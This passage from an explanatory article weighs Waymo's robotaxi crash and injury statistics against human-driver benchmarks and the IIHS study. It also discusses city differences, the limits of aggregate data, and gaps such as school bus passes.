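Crash rates are closer to what people mean by safety, and companies have less discretion in deciding whether an air bag went off or someone went to hospital. Waymo's data through June 2026 cover 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82 per cent fewer causing any injury, and 93 per cent fewer injuring pedestrians, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo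 sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

To produce these figures, Waymo counts the crashes its cars had while driving without a human driver. It then estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. Kris Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, explains the adjustments for vehicle type, road type and geography in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which is sensible because fault can be disputed.

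The serious-injury figure rests on few crashes, but enough to rule out luck as the explanation. In the previous edition, which covers about 220 million miles through March, Waymo reports 47 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94 per cent reduction. That implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. Chance could have changed that percentage considerably, but the true reduction is still very probably between 82 and 99 per cent. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, compared with 11 expected for human drivers.

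Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, which is roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce three or four deaths, so even zero deaths over that distance would be weak evidence of a large improvement.

The main independent assessment, the IIHS study of July 2026, supports the same conclusion. It covered 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

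The researchers had to judge from short narratives which crashes a person would have reported, and they could have excluded too many. If Waymo had crashed at the human rate, it would have had about 203 reportable crashes. But the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 139 crashes to erase the difference, which seems very unlikely.

IIHS did its own analysis, but it relied on crash reports that Waymo wrote and mileage that Waymo volunteered. Sceptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times warn that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents, as Cruise did in 2023. Serious injuries are harder to hide than minor collisions because police and hospitals keep their own records, so underreporting probably has the least effect on the serious-injury figure, which is Waymo's most impressive.

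The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs reports a reduction in reportable crashes of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. A San Francisco official who quotes the overall reduction of 68 per cent is therefore relying mostly on data from other cities.

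Critics also object to comparing Waymos with the average human driver, who may be drunk, tired or driving an old car, while a Waymo is new and full of sensors. Infobae reports the argument that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an alert person in a modern car, but a weaker one to the claim most relevant to public health, which is that a Waymo trip is less likely to injure someone than an average car trip in the same area.

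These findings don't necessarily apply to other companies or conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who helped build California's crash dashboard, told the Los Angeles Times that automated vehicles are "likely quite safer" than human drivers in most conditions, but only within the places where they are allowed to operate today. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco thinks the best systems have fewer collisions than people do, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry. IIHS could calculate a driverless crash rate only for Waymo because it lacked mileage data from the other companies.

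### How safe cars can keep breaking the same rule

Waymo's low injury rate and its recurring specification gaps are probably both real. Many of the worst human crashes involve alcohol, distraction, fatigue or speeding. A computer that avoids all four can prevent a large share of serious injuries even if its specification doesn't cover how to handle a fire hose. Most specification gaps cause delay or brief danger without a collision.

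In the autumn of 2025, for example, Waymo received about 1.7 citations a week for its school bus passes, or one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the fleet would make about 61 such passes in a 36-week school year. If one pass in 1,000 injured a child, an injury would occur about once in 16 years. Injury statistics would not reveal this risk, and the company could report excellent results throughout. If the fleet grew tenfold and nobody closed the gap, the interval would shrink to about a year and a half.

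The crash rate also leaves out some kinds of harm. If a patient gets worse while a stopped robotaxi blocks their ambulance, the harm isn't counted because there was no crash. The 40-minute ambulance delay that San Francisco officials reported during the blackout therefore does not affect Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

An injury rate averages over past driving, so it is the right evidence for a passenger who wants to know whether an ordinary ride is likely to injure them. It is much weaker evidence about what the next car will do at a school bus, because encounters with school buses are a tiny part of that driving. A well-documented gap in how the car handles school buses is good evidence about that encounter but little evidence about the typical ride.

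This is why two seemingly opposite warnings are both reasonable. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". Koopman argues, according to Infobae, that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Adkins is right about the average risk of injury, but a single video with a time and place may be more useful than the whole dashboard for finding specification gaps.

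The table lists the uses that each number can bear.

| Number | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| One company's miles per disengagement over time, such as Nuro's fall from 2,044 to 646 | A request for an explanation, or a claim about progress if routes, drivers and reporting stayed the same | A claim that the cars became safer or more dangerous |
| Miles per disengagement across companies, such as 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox | Almost nothing without miles by road type and a common reporting standard | A ranking |
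| Remote requests per mile | An estimate of staffing needs and of dependence on people | A claim that driving improved or that a gap closed |
| Waymo's 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes | A claim that average injury risk was well below the human benchmark in five areas | Claims about deaths, other companies or unfamiliar conditions, or that few gaps remain |
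| IIHS's 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes | Independent support for a lower crash rate in 2021 to 2024 | A claim about current software, or about every city |
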